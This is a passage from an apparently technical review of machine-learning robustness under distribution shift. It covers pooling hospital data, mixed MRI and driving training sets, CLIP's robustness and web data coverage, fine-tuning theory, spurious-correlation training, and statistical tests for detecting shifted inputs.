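Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, considered a developer who wants a model for one particular hospital and can borrow data from others. They proved a lemma about when a new source makes the training data as a whole less like the test data. If δ measures how far a dataset is from the test data, and the new source supplies n_k of the n training examples, the training set gets no closer to the test data whenever

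δ(new source) − c · n / n_k ≥ δ(whole training set).

The term c is the weighted average of the sources' distances minus the distance of the whole training set. It is large when the sources' peculiarities cancel out.

Suppose that half of the target hospital's patients are over 65, but 90% of those in the existing training data are. If δ is the gap between these percentages, it starts at 40 points. An equally large source in which every patient is over 65 has a gap of 50 points. Adding it brings the combined share to 95% and widens the gap to 45 points. The average of the two sources' gaps is also 45, so c is zero and the condition holds. But a source that looks unsuitable by itself can be the most useful one to add. If only 10% of the patients in a source of the same size are over 65, its gap is also 40 points, but adding it brings the combined share to 50% and closes the gap. Here c is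 40 points and the condition fails.

The lemma concerns distance, not accuracy, and as with the Ben-David bound, a greater distance need not mean more errors.

Shen and colleagues then tested the effect of adding real data, using eICU, a database of US intensive-care records. They used 1,500 patient stays from each of 12 hospitals for training and 400 from each for testing, and trained models to predict which patients would die. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. At hospital 73, a model trained only on hospital 199's patients had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's own patients. Only 1.9% of the patients at hospital 73 died, so its training data contained about 28 deaths.

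To predict which sources would help, the researchers trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more easily the classifier separated them, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race were not significantly linked to performance. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826 despite the larger training set.

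But similarity is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the change in AUC was −0.30, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation between pairs of hospitals. With one type of neural network, adding even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved the results at hospital 443. A better average also did not guarantee better results for every group. Adding the three most similar hospitals cut accuracy for the worst demographic group at hospital 199 from 75% to 50%, although the same strategy raised it from 58% to 83% at hospital 443. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to small samples, and with 400 test patients per hospital, both changes could be largely chance.

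### Pooling intensive-care data for a new hospital

A developer supplying a model to many hospitals may have no data from some of them. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, studied this situation using more than 300,000 intensive-care stays from four sources: a Dutch hospital, a Swiss hospital, the US hospital that supplies the MIMIC database, and eICU, a database covering 208 US hospitals. Their models predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They trained models on each source separately and on three sources together, always testing on a source left out of training.

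The table gives the AUC for one of the three types of neural network tested. The last column is for models trained on patients from the test source.

| Prediction | Tested on | Worst single outside source | Best single outside source | Three outside sources pooled | Own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Dutch hospital | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.839 |
| Death | Swiss hospital | 0.746 | 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.859 |
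| Death | eICU | 0.730 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| Death | MIMIC | 0.756 | 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.869 |
| Kidney injury | Dutch hospital | 0.704 | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| Kidney injury | Swiss hospital | 0.645 | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Kidney injury | eICU | 0.640 | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.875 |
| Kidney injury | MIMIC | 0.641 | 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.876 |
| Sepsis | Dutch hospital | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.753 |
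| Sepsis | Swiss hospital | 0.672 | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.785 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.597 | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.741 |
| Sepsis | MIMIC | 0.657 | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.816 |

Pooling beat the worst single source in all 12 rows, often by a wide margin. This matters because a developer without data from the new hospital cannot know which source will work well there. Compared with the best single source in each row, pooling did better every time for sepsis, worse every time for kidney injury, and better half the time for death. Across the three types of network, pooling did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons for kidney injury and better in 9 of 12 for sepsis.

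Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that each additional training hospital improves the chance that at least one resembles a new hospital. They expect a pooled model to do at least about as well as a model trained on the most suitable source, but the kidney injury results fall short of that. This may be because their training method gave every source equal weight regardless of size, which could have diluted the more useful sources. For kidney injury in the MIMIC data, a model trained on eICU scored 0.848, while one trained on the Swiss hospital scored 0.641. The sources also recorded very different rates of kidney injury, from 18.6% of stays at the Dutch hospital to 41.7% in MIMIC, which may partly reflect how they collected their data.

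The pooled models often overestimated risk, so a hospital would have to recalibrate them even where they ranked patients well. Five training methods designed to find patterns that hold across hospitals gave no consistent improvement. One of them, which penalises differences in error between hospitals, raised the AUC for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital from 0.683 to 0.754 but lowered it in eICU from 0.804 to 0.656.

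An earlier study, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018), was more encouraging. It found that a single model trained across many eICU hospitals transferred well to others, even compared with models retrained on each hospital's own data. Those hospitals are all in one country and share a database, so a new hospital is likely to have a close match among them. The four sources in the later study differed much more.

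### Mixed training data for MRI

Some of the clearest evidence for diverse training data comes from MRI. A scan is faster if the machine makes fewer measurements, and a neural network can then reconstruct the full image from the incomplete data. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, trained networks to do this from a quarter of the usual measurements.

The first experiments tested whether training on different kinds of scan together made reconstruction worse. A network trained on both knee and brain scans reconstructed each about as well as a network trained on that body part alone. This was still true when the mixed training set was halved to control for its size. Mixing image contrasts or magnetic field strengths did no harm either.

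Next, they tested networks on kinds of scan absent from training. In one experiment, they trained on knee images from six combinations of scanner and contrast and tested on brain images. Networks trained on the mixture had greater effective robustness than those trained on the best of the six subsets, even though they had used the brain images to choose that subset. The mixture was six times as large as each subset, so size may have contributed. But their comparison also included networks trained on a quarter of the images, and effective robustness excludes gains that follow from higher ordinary accuracy.

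In their largest experiment, Lin and Heckel trained networks on 13 datasets and tested them on four new ones. These networks did substantially better on the new datasets than networks trained on the largest public collection of knee or brain scans, without losing quality on that collection. They often still did worse than networks trained on the new datasets. This gap nearly closed for a set of brain scans viewed from the side, but the training data included front and top views from the same collection as those test scans, so the shift was fairly mild. Across the training sets, reconstruction quality rose with the similarity between the test images and the closest training images.

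A gap in the training data did not always matter. Networks trained on 4,500 brain images without abnormalities reconstructed abnormalities as well as networks trained on those images plus 2,500 with abnormalities. Training for too long could do harm. In one case, after about 15 passes through a set of brain images, further training still slightly improved the reconstruction of similar images but worsened the reconstruction of knee images.

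The task helps explain why mixing did so little harm. The laws of physics connect a patient's anatomy to the scanner's measurements, so the correct image does not depend on how common a disease is at the hospital. Recognising the source can even be useful. Lin and Heckel describe a simplified problem with two noise levels, where no single linear filter is ideal for both. A non-linear method can match the best filter for each, for instance by estimating the noise from the input and adjusting to it. In the X-ray experiment, however, similar information about the source gave the network a shortcut to the diagnosis.

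### Adding driving conditions

Some developers add conditions instead of sources. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained models to drive in a simulator built from recordings of real roads. They varied the setting, season, weather, time of day and type of road user. One model trained only on rural roads with cars, on dry summer days. A second also trained on the same roads at night, and a third added city driving by day.

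Adding rural night driving to the training data raised success in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, although the new data contained no cities. Adding city driving then raised success in rainy cities from 78.7% to 93.1% but lowered it on snowy rural roads from 99.4% to 94.1%. It is harder to explain why adding night driving lowered success on rural roads at night with animals from 86.2% to 80.8%. Each score comes from 100 simulated drives, so gaps of several points may partly reflect chance.

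Mallak and Maalouf attribute the losses to a model's limited capacity to fit several conditions at once. The losses were small compared with the largest gains, and success in the original conditions stayed above 98%. The broader model is the obvious choice for a car that will drive in cities, though a car that stays on snowy country roads would do slightly better without the city data.

Both the amount of data and the choice of conditions mattered. With a simpler model, increasing the summer driving recordings from 5 to 14 raised average success in unfamiliar conditions from 52.4% to 57.2%. A model trained on one recording of autumn driving scored 51.5%, while one trained on five recordings of spring driving scored 45.4%. However, the averages do not cover identical tests, because each model's unfamiliar conditions depended on what it had trained on.

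### Strong shifts and mild ones

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model trained on extreme conditions can cope with milder ones. They trained networks on a mixture of upright handwritten digits and digits rotated by a fixed angle, then tested them at angles from 0 to 80 degrees in steps of 10.

Adding strongly rotated digits to the training data did not guarantee good results at smaller angles. At the mildest rotations, it could make a network perform worse than one trained only on upright digits. This may be partly because the training set stayed at 60,000 images, so adding a rotated set halved the number of upright ones.

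When digits were corrupted with random noise instead of rotated, training on heavy noise did protect against lighter noise. A likely reason is that noise destroys fine detail first. A network that can read a very noisy digit must rely on its overall shape, which is also visible when there is less noise. A digit turned by 80 degrees looks like a different shape, and a network can learn to recognise it without learning anything about the angles in between. Li and colleagues found both patterns in photographs altered to look poorly lit. Moderate darkening protected against milder darkening, but extreme darkening reduced accuracy on mildly darkened photographs and even on the originals.

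Robustness did not reliably extend from lower to higher noise either. Among networks trained on clean and very slightly noisy digits, those that did best at a moderate noise level lost more than 10 points of accuracy at the next level up. Adding more noise levels to the training data narrowed the differences between networks, but only slowly. A developer who knows that a camera will be used at every angle or light level should therefore sample the whole range rather than only its extremes.

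### What separates helpful from harmful additions

Whether adding data sources helps depends heavily on how much relevant data a developer already has. In the intensive-care study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, adding the other three sources to the Dutch hospital's own data raised the AUC for sepsis from 0.753 to 0.808. The Dutch data were the smallest of the four sources, with only 764 cases of sepsis. For kidney injury in eICU, where local cases were plentiful, adding the other sources lowered the AUC from 0.875 to 0.863. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, which compared a European university hospital with MIMIC, also concluded that outside data are useful only when local data are scarce or unavailable.

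The label also has to mean the same thing in every source. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models trained on data from many institutions did very well on other multi-institution data but much worse at a single hospital. Models built by the same method from that hospital's own records performed excellently. Admission to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local rules, so two children in the same condition may receive different care at different hospitals. This is concept shift between the sources, and a model trained on the pooled data learns an average policy that may not match any hospital's actual policy.

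Even when the labels agree, a source with an unusual rate of disease can create a shortcut, as happened with the X-rays. Before training, developers can look for this by comparing how common each label is in each source and checking whether a classifier can tell the sources apart. If the label rates clearly differ and the classifier can easily separate the sources, they can balance the data or test each group separately. They should also decide beforehand whether they care about average performance or performance on the worst-off group, since adding the same data can improve one and worsen the other.

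Where labels are consistent and no such shortcut arises, the benefit of new data depends mainly on whether they cover conditions the model will meet. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, separated coverage from quantity by producing the training and test images with an image generator. They trained a classifier on images from one half of the generator's range and tested it on images drawn increasingly from the other half. Doubling the number of training images left the drop in accuracy essentially unchanged, but drawing them from the whole range eliminated it. However, full coverage also meant that the test images were no longer out-of-distribution, and it was possible only because Friedman and Chowers controlled the generator and knew its entire range.

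## Experiments on models pretrained with web-scale data

Collecting images from the web is the closest most developers can get to covering every condition. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images often do well on tests where models trained on smaller collections do badly. They may have learned from broad data to generalise to unfamiliar inputs, or the data may contain so many kinds of image that few tests are unfamiliar. If the second explanation is right, the models could still fail on images the web lacks, such as those from a new type of medical scanner. Controlled experiments suggest that it accounts for most of the success on sketches and paintings, although broad data also improve generalisation to some extent.

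### CLIP and the source of its robustness

OpenAI trained CLIP, a model it introduced in 2021, on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP uses one network for images and another for text, and each converts its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar when an image and a text belong together and less similar when they do not. To classify a photograph, the user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one that best matches the image. This is called *zero-shot* classification because CLIP needs no further training for the task.

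Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of ImageNet's test set, whereas CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP also did better on several other shifts than its ordinary accuracy would predict, which is called high effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of written descriptions at test time, and the method of matching images with text.

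Earlier experiments with subsets of ImageNet had shown that dataset size alone does not raise effective robustness. To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than CLIP.

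Another experiment removed language from a collection on which CLIP-style training does produce robustness. A model was trained on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then fine-tuned on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. Its effective robustness was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions, which scored 37.9% and 19.9%. In more than a hundred experiments with different written descriptions, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell substantially. Other methods that learn by matching pairs gave little or no effective robustness when their training images came from ImageNet.

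Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from its more diverse training distribution. Their experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters more than the other four factors, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because the Flickr collection also differs from ImageNet in other ways.

### Mixing web sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether combining several web sources produces a more robust model than any one of them, as it should if diversity were enough. The sources were Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock and two broader collections of web pages, each supplying between 5 and 15 million pairs of images and captions.

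No source was best for every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, one of the broader collections. Its effective robustness fell between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from one source alone, and so did that of a model trained on all 30 million pairs. As the proportions changed, effective robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

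They proved a matching result for a simple linear classifier. In their analysis, each source has its own ideal set of weights, and training on a mixture produces a weighted average of them. The line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift then has a slope between the slopes for the two sources. They also found that averaging the outputs of models trained on separate sources gave almost the same line as training one model on everything, which makes it possible to predict the effect of a new source with little compute.

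Nguyen and colleagues describe mixing data sources as diluting the robustness of the best one. But the best source depends on the shift, so a developer who does not know which shift to expect cannot choose the best source in advance. A mixture is at least more robust than the worst source, much as training on pooled intensive-care data worked better than training on the worst single source of patients.

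### Removing the closest matches

Sketches are a useful test of generalisation because ImageNet contains very few of them and the web contains many. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million image–text pairs used to reproduce CLIP. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set of sketches, had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those without a similar image there.

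To find out how much these matches mattered, the researchers removed every web image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14% on the sketches. The researchers concluded that close matches explained little of CLIP's advantage and that CLIP had learned more general features because its training data was large and diverse.

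However, the filter left many other sketches in the training data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the filter removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats. The model could then have learned what sketches look like from the cats and what dogs look like from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility but had no reliable way to find every sketch among 200 million images.

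### Removing every sketch and painting

Members of the same group then built such a filter. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) divided images by texture into natural images and *renditions*. Natural images, such as photographs and high-quality computer graphics, preserve fine texture, while renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, have flat or simplified textures. A third category held ambiguous images, including collages and pictures that were mainly text.

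The researchers labelled 19,000 random images from the web collection by hand, along with 12,000 images from standard test sets. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the web images and kept the rest for validation. They set strict thresholds because missing even a small percentage of sketches would leave many in the training data. Of the validation images that a classifier assigned to its category, 98% belonged there. The thresholds excluded about 64% of the web collection as ambiguous, leaving about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. At least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily filtered collection from the 2023 study were renditions.

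The researchers also cleaned the test sets, because in several of them at least 5% of the images belonged to the wrong category. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of about 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
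| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample, although they were slightly more accurate on natural images. Replacing natural images in the training data with clear renditions improved accuracy on renditions just as much as using the random sample did, so the renditions were enough to explain the improvement, even though the random sample also contained many ambiguous images that might have helped.

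Training on more natural images did not close the accuracy gap. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the random-sample model on most rendition test sets.

Natural images still helped somewhat. An accuracy of 17.81% is far better than the roughly 0.1% expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. But training on a few renditions worked better than training on a much larger number of natural images. The best overall results came from mixtures with large shares of both, although the paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about which share should be larger.

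The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs sketches or similar art in its training data, but not close matches for a particular test sketch. Their results concern only one kind of shift. On ObjectNet and other test sets of photographs, the model trained only on natural images was about as robust as the one trained on the random sample. That may be because the web already contains many photographs with unusual angles and backgrounds, but the researchers did not test this by removing those photographs from the training data.

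If a model recognises sketches because its training data covered them, a high score on sketches is weak evidence of how it will handle a kind of image that the data lack. Whether the ability comes from coverage or generalisation hardly matters to someone who just wants a model that recognises sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger datasets and other kinds of shift, but they have tested neither.

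### Distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

Removing training images requires retraining the model, which is expensive and often impossible for outsiders. Researchers can instead create test images that are probably absent from the web. An older test, ImageNet-C, added blur, noise, simulated weather and digital artefacts to photographs, but such images are common online. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six highly artificial distortions, each at five levels of intensity, and tested 58 models on 16 broad categories, such as dogs, chairs and bottles.

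They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Each person had 2.5 seconds to look at an image and then 2 seconds to choose a category. The practice images had different distortions from the test images, so participants could not learn the test distortions in advance.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. The fine-tuning columns are for a large model pretrained on two billion web images. "Best model" is the model with the highest overall score, and "best person" is the highest human score for each distortion.

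| Distortion | Large model before fine-tuning | Same model after fine-tuning on the distortions | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace each part | 45.2% | 80.6% | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines: short strokes replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched: parts of the image and its colours move sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
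| Checkerboard: brightness changes from square to square | 88.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the image | 64.4% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers: patches from other photographs cover the image | 24.6% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | 57.3% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Most models did much worse on the distorted images than on undistorted ones. The large model in the table scored 99.8% on clean images from the same categories and 57.3% on the distorted ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54.1% on the distorted images and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, though newer models have since replaced both. But the size of the drop depends on how strongly Li and colleagues chose to distort the images. They set the highest intensities so that either people or a standard model would do no better than guessing.

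The top model beat the best human scores by about 12 points on average, and its lead was largest on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. People did better on the other three distortions. An older network trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, compared with about 6% for guessing. Web-scale pretraining probably explains part of the difference, but the newer models are also larger and have different designs.

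This is evidence that some models generalise to distortions they have not encountered before. The new test images were further from LAION than the ImageNet-C images were (about 70 against 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections). But this evidence is less direct than the evidence from removing sketches, because nobody has checked every web image for similar distortions. Some of the models were also pretrained on images with hidden parts, which may have prepared them for the stickers and shapes.

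Li and colleagues suspect the models sometimes succeed by using shortcuts. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, so a model may guess from whatever background remains. That guess would be wrong if the background were misleading. The models and the people also tended to misclassify different images, so equal accuracy does not mean they recognise objects in the same way.

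Training data that covers the test distortions still makes a large difference. Fine-tuning the large model on about 336,000 distorted images raised its average accuracy from 57.3% to 87.7%. Li and colleagues did this only to check that the distorted images still contained enough information, since training on the test distortions defeats the purpose of the test.

### What pretraining can add to fine-tuning

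Many developers *fine-tune* a pretrained model by continuing its training on examples of their own task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a theorem about the effect of pretraining in this setting. It concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results. After fine-tuning, its weights are

ŵ = w* + w₀⊥

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second term, w₀⊥, is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs. Each training step changes the weights by a sum of multiples of those inputs, so it cannot alter the perpendicular part.

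A cat-and-dog classifier with two features illustrates this. Ear shape is 1 for a typical dog and −1 for a typical cat, and darkness is 0 by day and 1 at night. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight and outputs "dog" if the sum is positive. If all the fine-tuning photographs come from the daytime, training might give ear shape a weight of 2, whatever its starting weight. Darkness is always 0 in these photographs, so its weight never changes. If that weight started at 3, a typical cat at night would score −2 + 3 = 1 and be labeled a dog. Pretraining on night photographs could have brought the weight close to 0, giving the cat a score of about −2 and the correct label.

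Pretraining cannot correct a bias in the fine-tuning data in the same way. If most of the dogs in those photographs are outdoors, fine-tuning gives the background a weight that reflects this, and the final weight is the same whether or not pretraining had taught the model to ignore backgrounds. Pretraining can therefore change the classifier's behaviour only on inputs outside the *span* of the fine-tuning data, meaning inputs that are not weighted sums of the fine-tuning inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that this change is an improvement, which depends on what the pretraining data covered.

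The proof assumes that training continues until the weights settle, and it does not cover neural networks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether networks follow the same pattern, using two in-support and two out-of-support shifts made from ImageNet. In one in-support shift, half the training images had a colour tint that indicated their class, while the test images had random tints. In the other, class frequencies differed between the training and test images. For the out-of-support shifts, networks trained on ordinary images were tested on tinted or upside-down ones.

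Pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to the out-of-support shifts but almost none to the in-support ones. The one exception among the in-support shifts was when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Images with other tints were so rare that the shift was close to an out-of-support one, and the pretrained networks may have learned more from those few examples.

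The researchers also compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet alone. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches. On ImageNetV2, which looks much like ImageNet, none was more than 1.80 percentage points above the line. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image–text pairs.

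CLIP's small loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 was for the zero-shot model, whereas all 55 of these models had been fine-tuned, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes a robust model can therefore lose much of the benefit of its broad pretraining data.

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the sketches by whether they looked like ImageNet images (in-support) or not (out-of-support), pretraining helped more with the out-of-support group. This agrees with the theorem, but only 162 of the 50,889 sketches were in-support. Their method also classed about 81% of ImageNetV2 as out-of-support, yet pretraining helped little there. They suggest that those images are harder rather than unfamiliar in appearance. The distinction between in-support and out-of-support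 shifts is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to when pretraining will help.

### Small, balanced datasets

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs and fine-tuning data cause the biases, a developer may do better with a small, carefully balanced fine-tuning set than with a large, varied one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. There, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and then misclassify blond men.

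They made a balanced set of just 64 images, all of women. Half were original photographs, and half were copies in which an image-editing model had changed the hair from blond to another colour or the reverse. Everything else in each pair stayed the same, so gender, age and hairstyle could not help predict whether the hair was blond.

A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 images had high average accuracy and much better worst-group accuracy than expected from the usual trend. Fine-tuning the same model on all of CelebA gave little such improvement. The small set was far less diverse, but it did not contain the shortcut. Pretraining had given the model much of what it could not learn from the small set, including the ability to recognise hair colour in men. Models without pretraining also became more robust with balanced data, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy.

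To use this method, the developer must know what the label should depend on and be able to edit the rest of the image reliably. This is easier for hair colour than for a disease that affects several parts of an X-ray.

Broad pretraining and balancing can also work together. In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2012, tested them on images from 2016 and 2017, and measured accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Pretraining improved effective robustness, and so did retraining the model's last layer with equal weight on every region. The two methods mostly corrected different errors, and combining them gave the best result.

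### Training on many spurious correlations

Balancing a dataset removes only the shortcuts that someone has identified. A more ambitious approach is to train on many different spurious correlations, in the hope that the model learns to avoid new ones too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that answer multiple-choice questions about images.

The researchers began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o suggested which errors might come from spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. For each one, the researchers generated images with and without the misleading feature, such as an umbrella held on a sunny day, which could lead a model to answer that it was raining. They kept 124 cases in which adding the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 percentage points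 or more.

On the 124 original questions, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The best scored 37.9%, whereas the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. These results exaggerate the weakness, especially for GPT-4o, because every question began as one of its mistakes. The new images give a fairer comparison, although the researchers still chose the cases for their difficulty. Accuracy on the new images with the misleading feature ranged from 23% to 51%, so broad pretraining had not removed these shortcuts.

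The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for most of the correlations and tested them on held-out correlations. Llama's accuracy on the unseen correlations rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, and Qwen's rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions instead raised Llama's accuracy only to 48.8% and left Qwen's almost unchanged. Accuracy on unseen correlations increased as the researchers replaced more of the ordinary training questions with examples of spurious correlations.

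The training that produced these gains also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. Adding ordinary questions to the training set made these drops smaller, but it also reduced accuracy on unseen correlations to 71.2% for Llama and 64.8% for Qwen.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to pay more attention to the whole scene, and that their accuracy on ordinary questions had partly depended on shortcuts. The models may instead have learned a simpler rule. The most obvious cue in these training images is meant to suggest a wrong answer, so a model can score well by rejecting whatever answer that cue suggests. This rule would work for unseen correlations of the same kind but fail on ordinary questions, where a person with an umbrella usually is in the rain. A test in which the obvious cue was right half the time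 would help distinguish the two explanations.

Instructions required fewer resources but were only a partial remedy. Asking GPT-4o to identify misleading features before answering raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, still about the level of random guessing, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 2 points.

More recent models have similar problems. *MMOOC* (2026) tested 18 models that handle images and text on more than 41,000 image-question pairs. The models had to refuse questions that did not fit the image, but still answer when the image just contained something distracting. They struggled to do both. Larger or generally more capable models were not necessarily more robust, though better prompts and further training on desired behaviour could help.

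## Tests of methods that detect changed inputs

Even models trained on web-scale data receive inputs that their training did not prepare them for. Shift detectors compare batches of inputs. In tests, they usually find large changes once they have a few hundred inputs, but they also flag harmless changes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors can flag a single input, but they miss many unfamiliar inputs, especially ones that resemble the training data.

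### Comparing a batch with reference data

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* compares one numerical feature, such as patients' ages, in two samples. For every value z, it finds the share of each sample at or below z, which is F_p(z) for the reference data and F_q(z) for the new data. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

If 40% of the reference patients and 55% of the new ones are 60 or younger, and the gap is smaller at every other age, Z is 0.15. The test raises an alarm if a gap this large would be rare between two samples from the same distribution. At the 5% level, it gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed.

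Single pixels carry little information, so KS tests for images often work better on the model's outputs. A classifier with ten classes gives every image ten probabilities, and the detector compares the distribution of each one between the original and new images. This needs no labels and no extra model, but it misses any change that doesn't affect the outputs.

An operator can also train a *domain classifier* to tell reference data from new data, training it on half of each set and testing it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 test inputs, half old and half new, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance. The inputs the classifier most confidently labels as new help the operator see what has changed.

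KS tests on single features miss changes in how features relate to one another. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) avoids this by comparing whole inputs. It uses a function k that scores the similarity of two inputs, and computes

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are reference inputs and y and y′ are new ones. If both samples come from the same distribution, pairs across the samples are about as similar as pairs within them, and the result is close to zero. To set the alarm threshold, the operator can repeatedly shuffle the two samples together, split them at random and recompute the value.

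### Sample size and repeated tests

For two samples of n points each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test at the 5% level flags a difference when the largest gap between their empirical cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is about 0.061 with 1,000 points per sample and 0.006 with 100,000.

Suppose the share of patients aged 60 or younger rises from 50% to 51%, and the share at or below any other age changes by less. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the test will rarely detect the change. With 100,000, it will almost always raise an alarm, although such a small change would hardly affect a tumour classifier. A system that processes many inputs therefore raises alarms over harmless changes. Its operator can reduce these alarms by also requiring the shares to differ by a minimum amount, such as 5 percentage points.

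Testing more features also produces more false alarms. If a monitor tests 14 independent features every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% a day, or about 15 days a month. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each feature at 0.05/14, or 0.36%, keeps false alarms to at most 5% of days. Dividing by 14 × 30 = 420 instead keeps the chance of any false alarm in a 30-day month below 5%. With 1,000 points on each side, the gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.061 to 0.080 with the daily correction and 0.099 with the monthly one, so the monitor misses more small but real changes.

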